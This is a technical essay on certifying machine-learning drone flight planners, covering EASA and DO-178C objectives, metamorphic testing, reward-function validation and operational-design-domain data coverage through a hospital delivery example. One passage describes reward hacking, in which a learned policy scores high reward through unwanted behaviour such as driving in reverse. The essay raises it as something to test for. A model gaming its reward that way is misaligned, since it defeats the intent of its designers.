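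If a neural network chooses the route, no one writes the rules for choosing it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from "shall" statements. A tester can still check finished routes against the high-level requirement, but no engineer can say which weights keep the drone out of a no-fly zone.

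*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes getting around this by treating training as part of the system's design. The finished network then becomes the low-level requirement, which programmers can code directly. It still doesn't trace to the high-level requirements, but DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so the lack of traceability has no formal consequence there. The paper also considers treating the weights as a configuration file, but rejects this because the developer would then have to verify all the behaviour the file produces.

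At level C, the objectives for low-level requirements do apply. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) uses a similar approach at that level for a network that reads airport signs, with tests to show that the network meets the high-level requirements. The paper acknowledges that it is impractical to identify the network's derived requirements, which come from design choices and have no parent at a higher level. The approach is also partly circular, because if the network is the requirement, testing the code against it shows only that the code reproduces the network. The evidence that the network plans good routes must come from tests against the high-level requirements, so these need to be more precise and complete than for conventional software.

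The approved system most like a learned flight planner is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe. A small network suggests the best altitude to a pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The FAA accepted Collins's method of showing compliance at level D. But a pilot considers each suggestion before acting on it, which may not happen when a planner routes a fleet of drones.

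### Constraints and preferences

Hard constraints, such as terrain clearance, closed airspace and the energy reserve, are easy to test because the tester can check a plan without knowing how the planner produced it. To check terrain clearance, a short program moves along the route, subtracts the height of the ground from the drone's altitude, and compares the smallest gap with the limit. The energy reserve is somewhat harder to check because the tester needs a trustworthy prediction of energy use, but the result is still a pass or a fail. A plan checker can repeat these tests while the drone is in service. However, a planner that never returns a route breaks no constraints, so the requirements must also specify when it has to return one.

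A test oracle is a means of deciding whether an output is correct. Testers often have none for preferences such as less noise, a shorter flight or less risk to people below. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) calls this the oracle problem and discusses it for autonomous drones. Suppose one route takes 9 minutes and passes over 400 people, while another takes 11 minutes and passes over 150, and both satisfy every constraint. One pilot might choose the first to spend less time in the air, and another might choose the second to put fewer people at risk. If the tester records the second route as the correct answer, a planner that chooses the first will fail the test, even though neither choice is a mistake.

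To define which is correct, a faster route or one that passes over fewer people, the developer can write a cost function that sets how many seconds of flight are worth one fewer person below. The route with the lowest cost is then correct by definition. But pilots who disagree about the two routes will probably disagree about the cost function as well, so although routes can be verified against the function, the function itself still has to be validated.

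### Testing preferences without a right answer

Once people have agreed on a cost function, the tester can compare the planner with an optimal solver, a slow program that finds the lowest-cost route in a given graph. The tester should compare the routes' costs and not their paths, because two very different routes can cost almost the same. A requirement might allow the planner's route to cost up to 5% more than the solver's. This method suits a network that replaces a slow algorithm, because the old algorithm can supply the reference answers overnight. But the solver's route is the best only for the graph, cost function and wind forecast it was given, so if the forecast is wrong, a planner can match the solver perfectly and still choose a poor route.

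Expert review can catch problems that the cost function leaves out, such as a route that passes low over a school as pupils are leaving. Experts are more likely to agree on whether a plan is acceptable than on whether it is the best, so the tester should ask whether it is acceptable. The tester should also decide in advance what to do when experts disagree. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which at least three experts check each image of a skin lesion and label it cancerous if in doubt. The equivalent here would be to reject a route if any of three pilots would refuse to fly it. This is cautious, but at five minutes per plan, three pilots would need a total of 250 hours to review 1,000 plans.

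Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a right answer by checking how outputs change when inputs change. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing reinforcement-learning policies, defines a metamorphic relation as:

$$\forall x, y:\quad r_i(x,y) \implies r_o(P(x),P(y))$$

Here $P$ is the program, $x$ and $y$ are two inputs, $r_i$ is a relation between the inputs, and $r_o$ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. For example, $x$ and $y$ could describe the same flight, with more headwind in $y$. The predicted energy use for $y$ must then be at least as high as for $x$. The tester can check this without knowing the true energy use in either case.

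The relation that a stronger headwind should not lower predicted energy use is valid for a fixed route, but not for a planner that can change routes. Suppose a quiet detour uses 50 units of energy and has no noise penalty, while a direct route uses 40 units and has a noise penalty of 11. The planner correctly chooses the detour, because its total is 50 and the direct route's is 51. If a headwind raises the energy use of both routes by 20%, the totals become 60 and 59, so the planner correctly switches to the direct route. Its predicted energy use then falls from 50 to 48 despite the stronger headwind. The relation should also specify a fixed airspeed, since a multirotor hovering in a light breeze can use less power than one hovering in still air.

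Other relations test the choice of route. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) compares a policy's performance on a problem and on an easier version of it, to distinguish a bad decision from a failure that no policy could have avoided. If the policy does worse on the easier version, it has a bug. For a flight planner, the tester could remove a no-fly zone, which can't make the best available route worse. If the planner's new route is worse than its old one, the planner has missed a better option.

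Eniser and colleagues tried this on three Atari-like games with relations they wrote by hand. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023), Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues generated the relations automatically for classical planning problems. They found bugs much faster than with oracles that search for a better plan, and combining the two methods almost always worked best. Planning a drone flight through a city with changing winds is far more complex than these problems, but a tester can still create an easier version of it by removing a no-fly zone.

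*Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) replaces one action in a successful plan with an unnecessary one and has the planner continue from there. If the altered plan is better, the original wasn't optimal. A drone tester could do this by adding an unnecessary waypoint. *Decictor* (2024) tests a driving system by changing the behaviour of other road users in ways that don't affect the best path. From six starting scenarios, it found an average of 63.9 cases where the car then took a worse path. The drone equivalent would be to move another drone that is far from the route.

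Relations can also reveal when an improvement in one quantity hides a decline in another. *A Metamorphic Artificial Age Score Decision-Support Prototype for Flight-Log-Based Drone Propeller Health* (2026) tests a maintenance score that should get worse when the motors become unbalanced, even if the battery is under less stress. The tests found violations of this relation. Any planner that adds several criteria into one score could have a similar fault, such as accepting a route closer to a building because it is quieter.

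*Gimitest* warns that satisfying these relations is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A network that predicts the same energy use for every flight would always pass the headwind test, so the tester also needs some accurate reference values from real flights or a trusted simulator.

### The reward function as an unwritten requirement

In reinforcement learning, training looks for the policy $\pi^*$ with the highest expected total reward:

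$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The training program uses only this sum, whatever the written requirements are.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) show that a drone can have a 100% success rate and still break a written requirement. They trained a simulated drone to deliver packages in a forest, with a written requirement to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In 20 flights past a single tree without wind, the drone avoided the tree every time, which counted as 100% success, but it came closer than 0.25 metres. They then changed the reward to penalise this, but don't report results for the retrained policy.

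The success rate also fell as the wind strengthened, to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second if obstacles don't vary in size. That seems too generous, because the policy had already broken the separation requirement in calm air and, if the 95% also comes from 20 flights, one of them failed.

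Imrie and colleagues compare written requirements with a reward function for a simulated delivery vehicle on wheels. The vehicle must reach its destination with energy left on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on at most 10% of missions. The reward increases as the vehicle approaches its destination, and decreases by 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and by 10 for a collision. One collision therefore reduces the reward as much as 100 steps in an unsafe zone. The requirements do not give this ratio. They set separate limits on unsafe steps and collisions, which the reward function omits.

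The developers' 1,000 tests seemed to show that the vehicle met all three requirements. It reached its destination on 60.2% of missions, spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and collided on 7.6% of missions. A separate team then ran 250 tests in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the vehicle failed two of the three requirements. Even the first result for unsafe zones was weak evidence, because the requirement limits the time on each mission and an average of 15.9 steps is compatible with many missions above 20.

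To validate a reward function, a developer should match each written requirement to a term in the reward and work out how much of one term the reward trades for another. Domain experts can then judge whether those trade-offs are acceptable. The developer should also check the sign of each term. Imrie and colleagues' printed formula subtracts a negative cost, which would reward collisions. This is probably a misprint, since the trained vehicle rarely collided, but the same error in a training program would be serious.

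The developer should also check the effect of the discount factor $\gamma$. Senczyszyn and colleagues use 0.99, which reduces a penalty 200 steps ahead to 13% of its size. With this setting, a flight planner could choose a long detour early in the flight because the later penalty for landing with too little charge is discounted so heavily.

Next, the developer can show experts pairs of complete flights, ask which flight in each pair is better, and check that it earns the higher reward whenever the experts agree. Finally, someone should look for reward hacking, where a policy earns a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which might damage its cargo. The final tests should measure the written requirements directly, and the team that designs them should keep them from the developers until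 training is over.

### From the concept of operations to the ODD

Requirements also need to include the conditions under which they apply. EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 has the applicant start with a concept of operations, which describes the users, their tasks, and how they share those tasks with the system. It should include both normal scenarios and ones where things go wrong. From this the applicant derives the operational domain (OD), the conditions in which the whole system will operate, and refines it into the operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component. The ODD can have extra parameters, and its ranges are often narrower than those of the OD. The objectives for the concept of operations also apply to reinforcement learning, unlike those for developing the learned component.

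*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EASA says what to define but not how to define it. It proposes a sequence of steps that includes dividing the system into functions before defining the operational design domain (ODD), so that the developer knows exactly which part is learned. The researchers tested the sequence on a collision-avoidance system and got a more detailed ODD than earlier attempts produced. The ODD of a flight planner is likely to be harder to define, because the planner's inputs include maps and the movements of other aircraft.

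The rest of this section uses an invented example. A hospital wants to send medicines and blood samples by drone to clinics up to 12 kilometres away. A neural network proposes a route and predicts its energy use. It was trained on routes that an optimal solver calculated. This is supervised learning, so EASA's objectives apply. A dispatcher enters the destination and payload, looks at the proposed route, and releases the drone.

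The drone can fly in winds of up to 15 metres per second, so the OD extends to 15. Suppose that the network's energy predictions are too inaccurate above 12. The developer then limits the ODD to 12, and the hospital uses a conventional planner in stronger winds. The ODD has eight parameters, which the developer divides into bins:

| Parameter | Bins | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 6 | 0 to 12 m/s, in steps of 2 |
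| Wind direction | 8 | 45-degree sectors |
| Temperature | 5 | −10 to 40 °C, in steps of 10 |
| Payload | 4 | 0 to 2 kg, in steps of 0.5 |
| Visibility | 4 | 1.5–3, 3–5, 5–10 and over 10 km |
| Population density | 5 | Under 5, 5–50, 50–500, 500–5,000 and 5,000–50,000 people per km² |
| Traffic density | 4 | 0, 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10 other aircraft within 5 km |
| Satellite-navigation quality | 3 | Position error under 2, 2–5 and 5–10 m |

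The bins form hundreds of thousands of combinations, which makes it hard to collect enough data. Ranges can also depend on each other. For example, the developer might allow payloads above 1.5 kilograms only in winds below 8 metres per second.

EASA's objectives DA-02 to DA-09 would apply as follows:

| Objective | What the applicant does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| DA-02 | Records the requirements for the learned component, including safety, security, function, operation and interfaces | Writes the five requirements below, among others |
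| DA-03 | Defines the ODD parameters and traces them to the OD | Links the 12 m/s wind limit to the drone's limit of 15 |
| DA-04 | Sets requirements for data quality | Specifies the accuracy of the solver's routes and keeps the test data separate |
| DA-05 | Sets requirements for preparing the inputs | Converts the wind into headwind and crosswind in the same way for training and service |
| DA-06 | Describes a preliminary architecture | Shows which parts are learned and which are conventional |
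| DA-07 | Validates all of the above | Asks pilots, weather experts and engineers to review the ranges |
| DA-08 | Passes derived requirements to the system and safety teams | Reports that the network can produce at most 20 waypoints |
| DA-09 | Validates the derived requirements and assesses their effects | Checks whether 20 waypoints are enough to avoid several closed zones |

The review under DA-07 should also look for missing parameters. None of the eight describes the shape of the terrain or the position of buildings. That may be acceptable while the hospital uses one fixed map, but the developer couldn't assume the same ODD would work in another city. Temporary airspace closures are a problem even on a fixed map. The developer could add a ninth parameter for them or use a conventional planner during unusual closures.

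Five testable requirements for the planner might then be:

1. Every route shall stay at least 100 metres outside closed airspace and, except during take-off and landing, at least 30 metres above terrain and obstacles. The tester calculates both distances from the map.
2. Every route shall leave at least 10% of a full charge at landing. The tester calculates this with an energy model that engineers have checked against real flights, and with wind data that the network didn't use.
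3. Whenever the solver finds a route that meets requirements 1 and 2, the planner shall return one within ten seconds. Its cost shall be no more than 5% above the solver's in 95% of test cases, and no more than 20% above in any case.
4. For a fixed route, airspeed and payload, adding 2 metres per second of headwind to any leg shall not lower the predicted energy use. The tester compares pairs of predictions.
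5. If any input is outside the ODD, the planner shall return no route, alert the dispatcher and record the input. The tester supplies values just inside and just outside each limit.

The developer can trace each test result to one of these requirements, but would also have to add limits on the network's own errors. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as a model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input.

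Requirement 3 is the only one that covers preferences, so it depends on the cost function. The hospital might accept more noise for an urgent blood delivery than for routine samples. It would then need two cost functions, each tested separately. It should also check a cost function's small terms, since these can change the route when two options score nearly the same.

Requirement 5 depends on accurate measurements. If the forecast is 11 metres per second and the actual wind is 14, the planner will treat the flight as within its ODD. The hospital would need to measure the wind before take-off and compare it with the forecast, but this wouldn't detect stronger winds further along the route.

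## Measuring whether the data cover the operating conditions

The hospital's planner learned from example routes, so its developer has to show that the examples include the conditions in which the drone will fly. Completeness is how fully a data set covers the relevant parts of the ODD. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes completeness from representativeness, which concerns how often each condition occurs and is covered in the next section. A data set with one flight in every kind of weather could be complete but unrepresentative, because most real flights take place in light wind.

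### Completeness depends on the bins

Wind speed is continuous, so no data set can contain every value between 0 and 12 metres per second. The developer has to divide the range into bins and check whether the data contain an example from each. The hospital's eight parameters have 6, 8, 5, 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 bins, giving 230,400 combinations.

Some of these combinations will never occur in service. Limiting payloads above 1.5 kilograms to winds below 8 metres per second removes 19,200 combinations and leaves 211,200 admissible ones. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, define coverage as a ratio:

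$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{admissible combinations with at least one example}}{\text{all admissible combinations}}$$

If the hospital had examples of 52,800 of its admissible combinations, the ratio would be 0.25. Stefani and colleagues consider coverage sufficient only when the ratio is 1.

The ratio means little unless the developer states the bins. With a single bin for each parameter, one flight would cover the whole ODD. If the developer narrows the wind-speed bins from 2 metres per second to 1, the number of combinations doubles, and a data set with exactly one example in each of the old combinations covers only half of the new ones.

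Stefani and colleagues recommend narrower bins wherever a parameter has more influence on safety. For the hospital, this means narrower bins for strong winds. At an airspeed of 20 metres per second, each kilometre takes the drone 11% longer when a headwind rises from 0 to 2 metres per second, but 25% longer when it rises from 10 to 12. Energy use therefore varies much more within the 10 to 12 bin.

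Routes are also harder to assign to bins than most of the inputs in published studies. A collision-avoidance system receives a few numbers describing one moment, but a 12-kilometre delivery may cross both farmland and a town, and the wind may change on the way. The developer could classify each route by its worst leg or count every leg separately. Counting legs fills more bins, but a filled bin then shows only that at least one leg met those conditions, and the planner may never have had to choose a whole route under them.

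The hospital's training examples come from an optimal solver, so it can fill a bin by computing a route instead of flying one. At one minute per route, a single computer would need 147 days to produce an example for each of the 211,200 combinations, and a hundred computers would need a day and a half. A developer who relied on recorded flights could never fill every bin.

### EASA's data objectives

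Objective DA-04 in EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 has the applicant write down the quality requirements for all the data used in training, testing and verification. These cover the data's relevance, origin, labelling, accuracy, resolution and protection from corruption, as well as completeness, representativeness and the independence of the data sets from each other. The DM objectives, for data management, then apply as follows:

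| Objective | What the applicant does | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| DM-01 | Identifies sources and collects data that match the ODD | Runs the solver across all the ranges and obtains weather records |
| DM-02 | Checks that the labels meet the requirements | Recalculates a sample of the solver's routes with a second program |
| DM-03 to DM-05 | Defines how to clean the data and turn them into useful inputs | Converts units, deals with missing readings and calculates headwind |
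| DM-06 | Divides the data into training, validation and test sets | Keeps the test routes away from the training team |
| DM-07 | Verifies the data throughout this process | Counts the examples in each combination of bins |
| DM-08 | Confirms at the end that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate | Checks that the test set covers the whole ODD |

The developer should measure completeness after cleaning, because cleaning can change it. EASA's suggestions for a missing value include deleting the record or filling the gap with the average. If the average temperature is 15 °C, filling the gap this way would make a flight at −5 °C count as a flight at 15 °C. EASA also suggests removing some outliers, which might be the only flights in the strongest winds.

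EASA wants the applicant to consider the completeness of all three data sets. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no examples with the other two, so an example that fills a bin in the training set cannot also fill that bin in the test set. The hospital would need at least 633,600 examples to fill every admissible combination in all three sets.

EASA says test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate. It allows surrogate models, which reproduce the results of a slower model, to be tested entirely on data from a high-fidelity model. The hospital's network imitates a solver, so it could arguably qualify as a surrogate model, but checking the solver's energy model would still require real flights.

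The objectives don't set a standard for completeness. For DM-07, EASA suggests dividing the inputs into "hyper-cubes", or multidimensional bins, and counting the points in each. The number of divisions depends on "the granularity required" for each parameter, and EASA doesn't specify how many points a bin needs. DM-08 calls for "the necessary level" of completeness in the test set without specifying that level. EASA expects applicants to settle these questions case by case, using several methods and a good deal of expert judgement. It also expects industry standards, such as the unfinished ED-324, to refine DA-04.

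Stefani and colleagues interpret EASA's wording strictly, as requiring coverage of every admissible combination, but the phrase "necessary level" also allows a weaker reading. Two other objectives, LM-16 and IMP-12, suggest evaluating performance "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", which is a far smaller task.

EASA wrote these objectives for learning from a fixed data set. In reinforcement learning, completeness is harder to measure because the policy's actions determine which situations it encounters. A policy that has learned to save energy may rarely encounter a nearly empty battery, so it gets little further training in that situation. The developer can start some simulated flights with the battery nearly empty, much as the second test team in Imrie and colleagues' study started its delivery vehicle close to an obstacle.

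### Covering pairs and larger combinations

The eight parameters form 28 pairs. Wind speed and wind direction have 6 × 8 = 48 combinations of bins, wind speed and temperature have 6 × 5 = 30, and so on. If $b_i$ is the number of bins for parameter $i$, the total is

$$\sum_{i<j} b_i\,b_j = 657$$

The payload rule excludes two of these value pairs, which leaves 655. Each flight covers 28 of them, one for each pair of parameters. The hospital needs at least 48 flights, because there are 48 combinations of wind speed and direction and each flight covers only one. A well-chosen set of around 50 flights, or 0.02% of the admissible combinations of all the parameters, could cover every value pair.

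Software testers call this pairwise or 2-way coverage. More generally, *t*-way coverage is the share of all combinations of *t* parameter values that appear in the data. For 3-way coverage, the hospital has 6,249 combinations before the payload rule and needs at least 240 flights to cover them. When *t* is 8, *t*-way coverage is the same as full coverage.

The argument for a small *t* is that many failures depend on only a few conditions. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues give two examples from self-driving cars in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*. In one, two conditions combined when a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. In the other, sensors missed street signs, lane markings and even pedestrians because of three conditions together, namely the car's shifting angle, the rain and the direction of the sun. A data set could contain every pair of those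 three conditions but never all three at once.

The same problem can arise in the hospital example. A cold battery delivers less energy, while strong wind and a heavy payload both increase demand. Suppose the data have no flights that combine a temperature below 0 °C, a wind of 10 to 12 metres per second and a payload of 1 to 1.5 kilograms, but contain every other combination. The data then cover all 655 pairs and 99.1% of the full combinations, with only 1,920 missing. Yet the missing flights may be the most likely to run out of charge. The developer therefore needs to check which combinations are missing as well as the ratio.

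A sensible compromise is to cover more combinations of the parameters that are likely to interact physically. Wind speed, wind direction, temperature and payload all affect energy use, and the developer could cover all 880 of their admissible combinations. Pairwise coverage might be enough for the other parameters. This relies on the engineers knowing which parameters interact, and they should check their assumptions against the network's errors.

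Kuhn and colleagues also suggest using these measurements to predict how a model trained on one data set will perform on another. Before using its planner in a new city, an operator could list the combinations that occur there but not in the training data. The list would not show whether the planner would make mistakes with those combinations.

### The VerticalCAS study

Stefani and colleagues tried their method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to change or maintain their vertical speed to avoid another aircraft. Its ODD has five variables, but they reduced two of them to a single bin before calculating any coverage:

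| Variable | Range | Original bins | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible values | 9 | 1 |

This reduced the number of combinations from 55,296,000 to 192,000.

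The method has five steps. The developer first groups related parameters where this is safe. For example, the hospital could replace wind speed and direction with six bins of headwind. This would cut its combinations from 230,400 to 28,800 but would hide the effect of crosswinds. Stefani and colleagues recommend checking that grouping does not hide such effects. They skipped grouping for VerticalCAS because it has so few variables.

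The developer then works out how the remaining parameters depend on each other and uses this to rule out some combinations. Some dependencies follow from physics, while others are statistical, such as fog tending to occur in light wind. The developer needs the authority's agreement to exclude combinations because they are statistically unlikely. Finally, the developer divides the parameters into bins and compares the admissible combinations with the data.

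For VerticalCAS, both of the dependencies came from physics. The first concerns whether the aircraft can get close enough to be in danger, which the paper defines as a vertical gap of less than 100 feet. In the simulated encounters the other aircraft flies level, so the gap can close at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. With $\tau$ seconds left, the largest gap in feet from which a conflict is still possible is

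$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\; 100 + \frac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right)$$

At 10 seconds, the method excludes vertical gaps larger than 633 feet. From about 26 seconds, it keeps the whole altitude range. The other constraint excludes encounters in which the vertical gap is growing, for example when the pilot's aircraft is below the other one and descending. This removes about half of the combinations.

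The data came from the researchers' earlier simulations and had 1.97 million rows. Nobody had designed those simulations to cover the ODD, and the results were low:

| | Before the constraints | After the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Combinations with data | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |
| Combinations still empty | 185,545 | 74,415 |

The 6,455 combinations that contain data have an average of about 305 rows each. A large data set can leave most of an operational design domain (ODD) empty if its examples are concentrated in the same parts of it.

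Coverage fell from 3.36% to 2.62%, although the data hadn't changed, because the constraints removed a part of the ODD that the data covered better than the rest. The data included 4,454 of the 115,584 removed combinations, or 3.9%. The number of empty combinations fell by 60%, from 185,545 to 74,415. The researchers' script lists those that remain, so a developer can turn each one into a new simulation and repeat the count until none are left.

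#### Were the reductions justified?

Stefani and colleagues dropped the previous advisory because it is meant to keep the system's advice consistent from one moment to the next, and they wanted to cover the geometry of encounters. They dropped the other aircraft's vertical speed because it was fixed in their simulations, so their own aircraft's vertical speed already determined the relative motion.

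Neither reason would be enough for an approval. A tester who doesn't know the previous advisory can't recognise a sudden change from "climb" to "descend", which is a failure. If a design used a separate network for each of the nine previous advisories, the ratio could reach 100% with eight of the networks untested. The fixed vertical speed matches the researchers' simulations but not the stated ODD, which allows climbs and descents of up to 3,200 feet per minute.

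The data fall in one bin for the other aircraft's vertical speed and include at most nine previous advisories. They can therefore cover no more than 6,455 × 9 = 58,095 of the 55,296,000 combinations in the full ODD, or about 0.1%.

The altitude constraint also depends on the other aircraft flying level. If that aircraft can climb or descend too, the paper's method adds the two maximum vertical speeds, and the largest relevant altitude gap at 10 seconds rises from 633 to 1,167 feet. The constraint would then have excluded some encounters that could end in a conflict.

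Excluding aircraft that are already separating is harder to defend, because the system under test might give advice that brings them back together. Suppose the pilot's aircraft is 300 feet below the other and descending, with 30 seconds to the closest approach. If the network wrongly advises a climb, climbing at an average of 600 feet per minute would bring the two aircraft to the same altitude at the closest approach. Stefani and colleagues call these encounters non-critical, which is true if the pilot continues as before. They also claim that the method preserves all safety-relevant combinations, but it removes these encounters, which are safety-relevant because of the advice the system might give.

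Stefani and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept meant to demonstrate the process rather than the particular numbers, and it succeeds at that. A developer using the method for an approval should first calculate coverage with every variable in the ODD, then justify each reduction separately.

Flight planning would probably benefit less from this kind of reduction. The payload rule removes only 8% of the hospital's combinations, and most relationships between weather, traffic and population are statistical. The method also can't yet handle categories with no natural order, such as the type of airspace. However, the drone's current route is a close equivalent to the previous advisory, because a planner's decision to revise the route in flight depends partly on it. A developer who dropped this input to reduce the number of bins would not know whether the tests included a planner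 that repeatedly changes the route.

### Alternatives to counting bins

A developer can also measure coverage from the positions of the data points, without choosing bins. Hirschle and colleagues compared three such methods, and Stefani and colleagues summarise the comparison.

The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. It gives a clear boundary but ignores gaps inside it. If the hospital treated each of its eight parameters as a simple range, flights at the 256 corners would produce a hull containing the entire ODD but occupy only about 0.1% of the combinations. Hulls also become difficult to calculate as the number of parameters grows.

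Another method is to draw a sphere of fixed radius around each data point and count the space inside the spheres as covered. The measured coverage depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100%. The developer must also put different units on one scale, for example by deciding how many metres per second of wind are equivalent to a kilogram of payload.

Hirschle and colleagues prefer kernel density estimation. This method places a smooth bump on each data point and adds the bumps, so the total is high where there are many examples and low where there are few. It works better with many parameters and helps find thinly covered regions. But someone still has to choose the width of the bumps and the lowest acceptable density, and these choices are at least as hard to explain to an authority as a list of bins.

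EASA also suggests principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most so that the points can be plotted along two or three of them. Clusters or empty areas in the plot may indicate missing data. The plot gives a quick first look, but a two-dimensional one could easily hide a gap that involves three of the hospital's eight parameters.

The nearest official example of a completeness check is in ForMuLA, a 2023 report by EASA and Collins Aerospace. As Stefani and colleagues describe it, the applicant divides the ODD into subspaces and verifies that each contains enough examples. ForMuLA suggests generating the examples with methods such as Latin hypercube sampling. For 1,000 flights, Latin hypercube sampling would divide each parameter's range into 1,000 slices and place one flight in each slice. This covers each parameter evenly but may miss particular combinations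 of values.

ForMuLA's own demonstration was much simpler. It compared mission patterns with operating environments, and the researchers judged the resulting distribution by eye. A developer could reasonably do this for a chart with a few dozen cells but not for one with 211,200, and the report doesn't specify how finely to divide the ODD. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* describes the same demonstration as an assessment of representativeness, which is understandable, since a count of examples per cell is a starting point for assessing both coverage and representativeness.

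The broadest practical comparison comes from MLEAP, a two-year EU-funded project to find ways of meeting EASA's objectives. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. The consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried methods on small public data sets before applying them to aviation. Its three aviation cases were transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

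None of the methods could isolate any of these factors. Most were designed for other purposes, so their results gave some general information about the data but did not directly measure completeness. The consortium concluded that no single tool is enough and that experts must interpret the results. EASA (2024) also noted a lack of tools designed for the task when it presented the project to industry.

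The consortium was still fairly positive and dismissed few of the methods. ACAS Xu is the most relevant case for a flight planner because its inputs, like the hospital's, are a short table of numbers. Its developers divided the ODD into smaller domains to suit 45 separate models. A planner could similarly use separate networks for light and strong winds, for example, which would make each domain easier to cover. The developer would then have to test what happens at the boundary, where a small change in the forecast switches the planner from one network to the other.

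### Missing parameters and thinly filled bins

The most serious objection to all these measures is that they can't reveal a parameter missing from the ODD, such as terrain in the hospital's case. If every training route crossed flat ground, the data could fill all 211,200 combinations and still contain no examples of the turbulent air behind a ridge. Adding terrain to the ODD with three bins would lower coverage from 100% to 33% for the same data.

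EASA relies on expert review under DA-07 to find factors missing from the operational design domain (ODD), and under DM-08 the applicant reassesses the ODD after collecting the data. These steps should reveal a missing factor as familiar to pilots as terrain, but they are less likely to reveal one that matters only to the network.

The MLEAP Consortium recommends using the trained model alongside the ODD to assess the data, because the model's errors can provide clues to missing conditions. If the network predicts energy use well for one flight and badly for another in the same combination of bins, the cause may be a condition that nobody listed, and the developer can look for what distinguishes the two flights. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes another approach, deriving the ODD from collected data. Neither approach helps if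 the missing condition never varied in the data, as with the flat ground. Trial flights in deliberately different places are the best protection against that.

A second objection is that a single example fills a bin, even if the planner handled that example incorrectly or would fail in other conditions in the same bin. Stefani and colleagues accept this and describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient. They cite an older model of software testing by Voas, in which a test reveals a fault only if it reaches the fault, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance affects the output. Filling a bin achieves only the first of these. They suggest adding faults deliberately and checking whether the tests detect them.

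Requiring more examples per bin is a partial remedy. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, do this for learned planners that steer cars. They describe each moment of a drive using nine recurring situations, such as crossing an intersection or following another vehicle, and count how often the same set of situations occurs in the training data. If a scene $s$ occurs $c(s)$ times and the developer wants at least $n$ examples, then

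$$\text{Coverage}(s) = \frac{\min(n,\,c(s))}{n}$$

If the target is 100 occurrences, a scene that occurs 40 times has a coverage of 0.4, and one that occurs 10,000 times has a coverage of 1. Braat and colleagues multiply the coverage by one minus a score for the scene's complexity, because a planner should need more practice on harder scenes. They found that the result correlates with a trained planner's performance.

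This approach would suit flight planning in one respect, because a developer could count situations that don't fit into numerical bins, such as a closed zone across the direct route or a narrow gap between tall buildings. But coverage can't exceed 1, so under this formula a scene with a complexity of 0.6 never scores above 0.4, however many examples the developer adds. Raising the target $n$ for complex scenes would be better.

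The examples also need to differ from each other. Braat and colleagues' data contain a snapshot every half second, so 100 examples of one car following another could come from 50 seconds of one drive. The hospital would have a similar problem with 100 routes to the same clinic on the same morning.

Even if the tests are independent, the developer needs many of them. If a planner passes 59 randomly chosen tests within one combination of bins, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate there is below 5%. Doing this for all 211,200 combinations would take about 12.5 million tests, or 86 days on a hundred computers if each test takes a minute. A failure rate just under 5% would also be far too high for a rule about closed airspace. The hospital could run this many tests only for the combinations where a mistake would be most dangerous, and would need other evidence for the rest.

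## Representative data, simulation and rare conditions

Suppose the hospital's developer tests the planner on data from every combination of bins. The average failure rate could still be far from the rate in service, because the average depends on how many tests fall in each bin. Data are representative when each condition occurs as often in them as in operation, and a data set designed to fill every bin is rarely representative.

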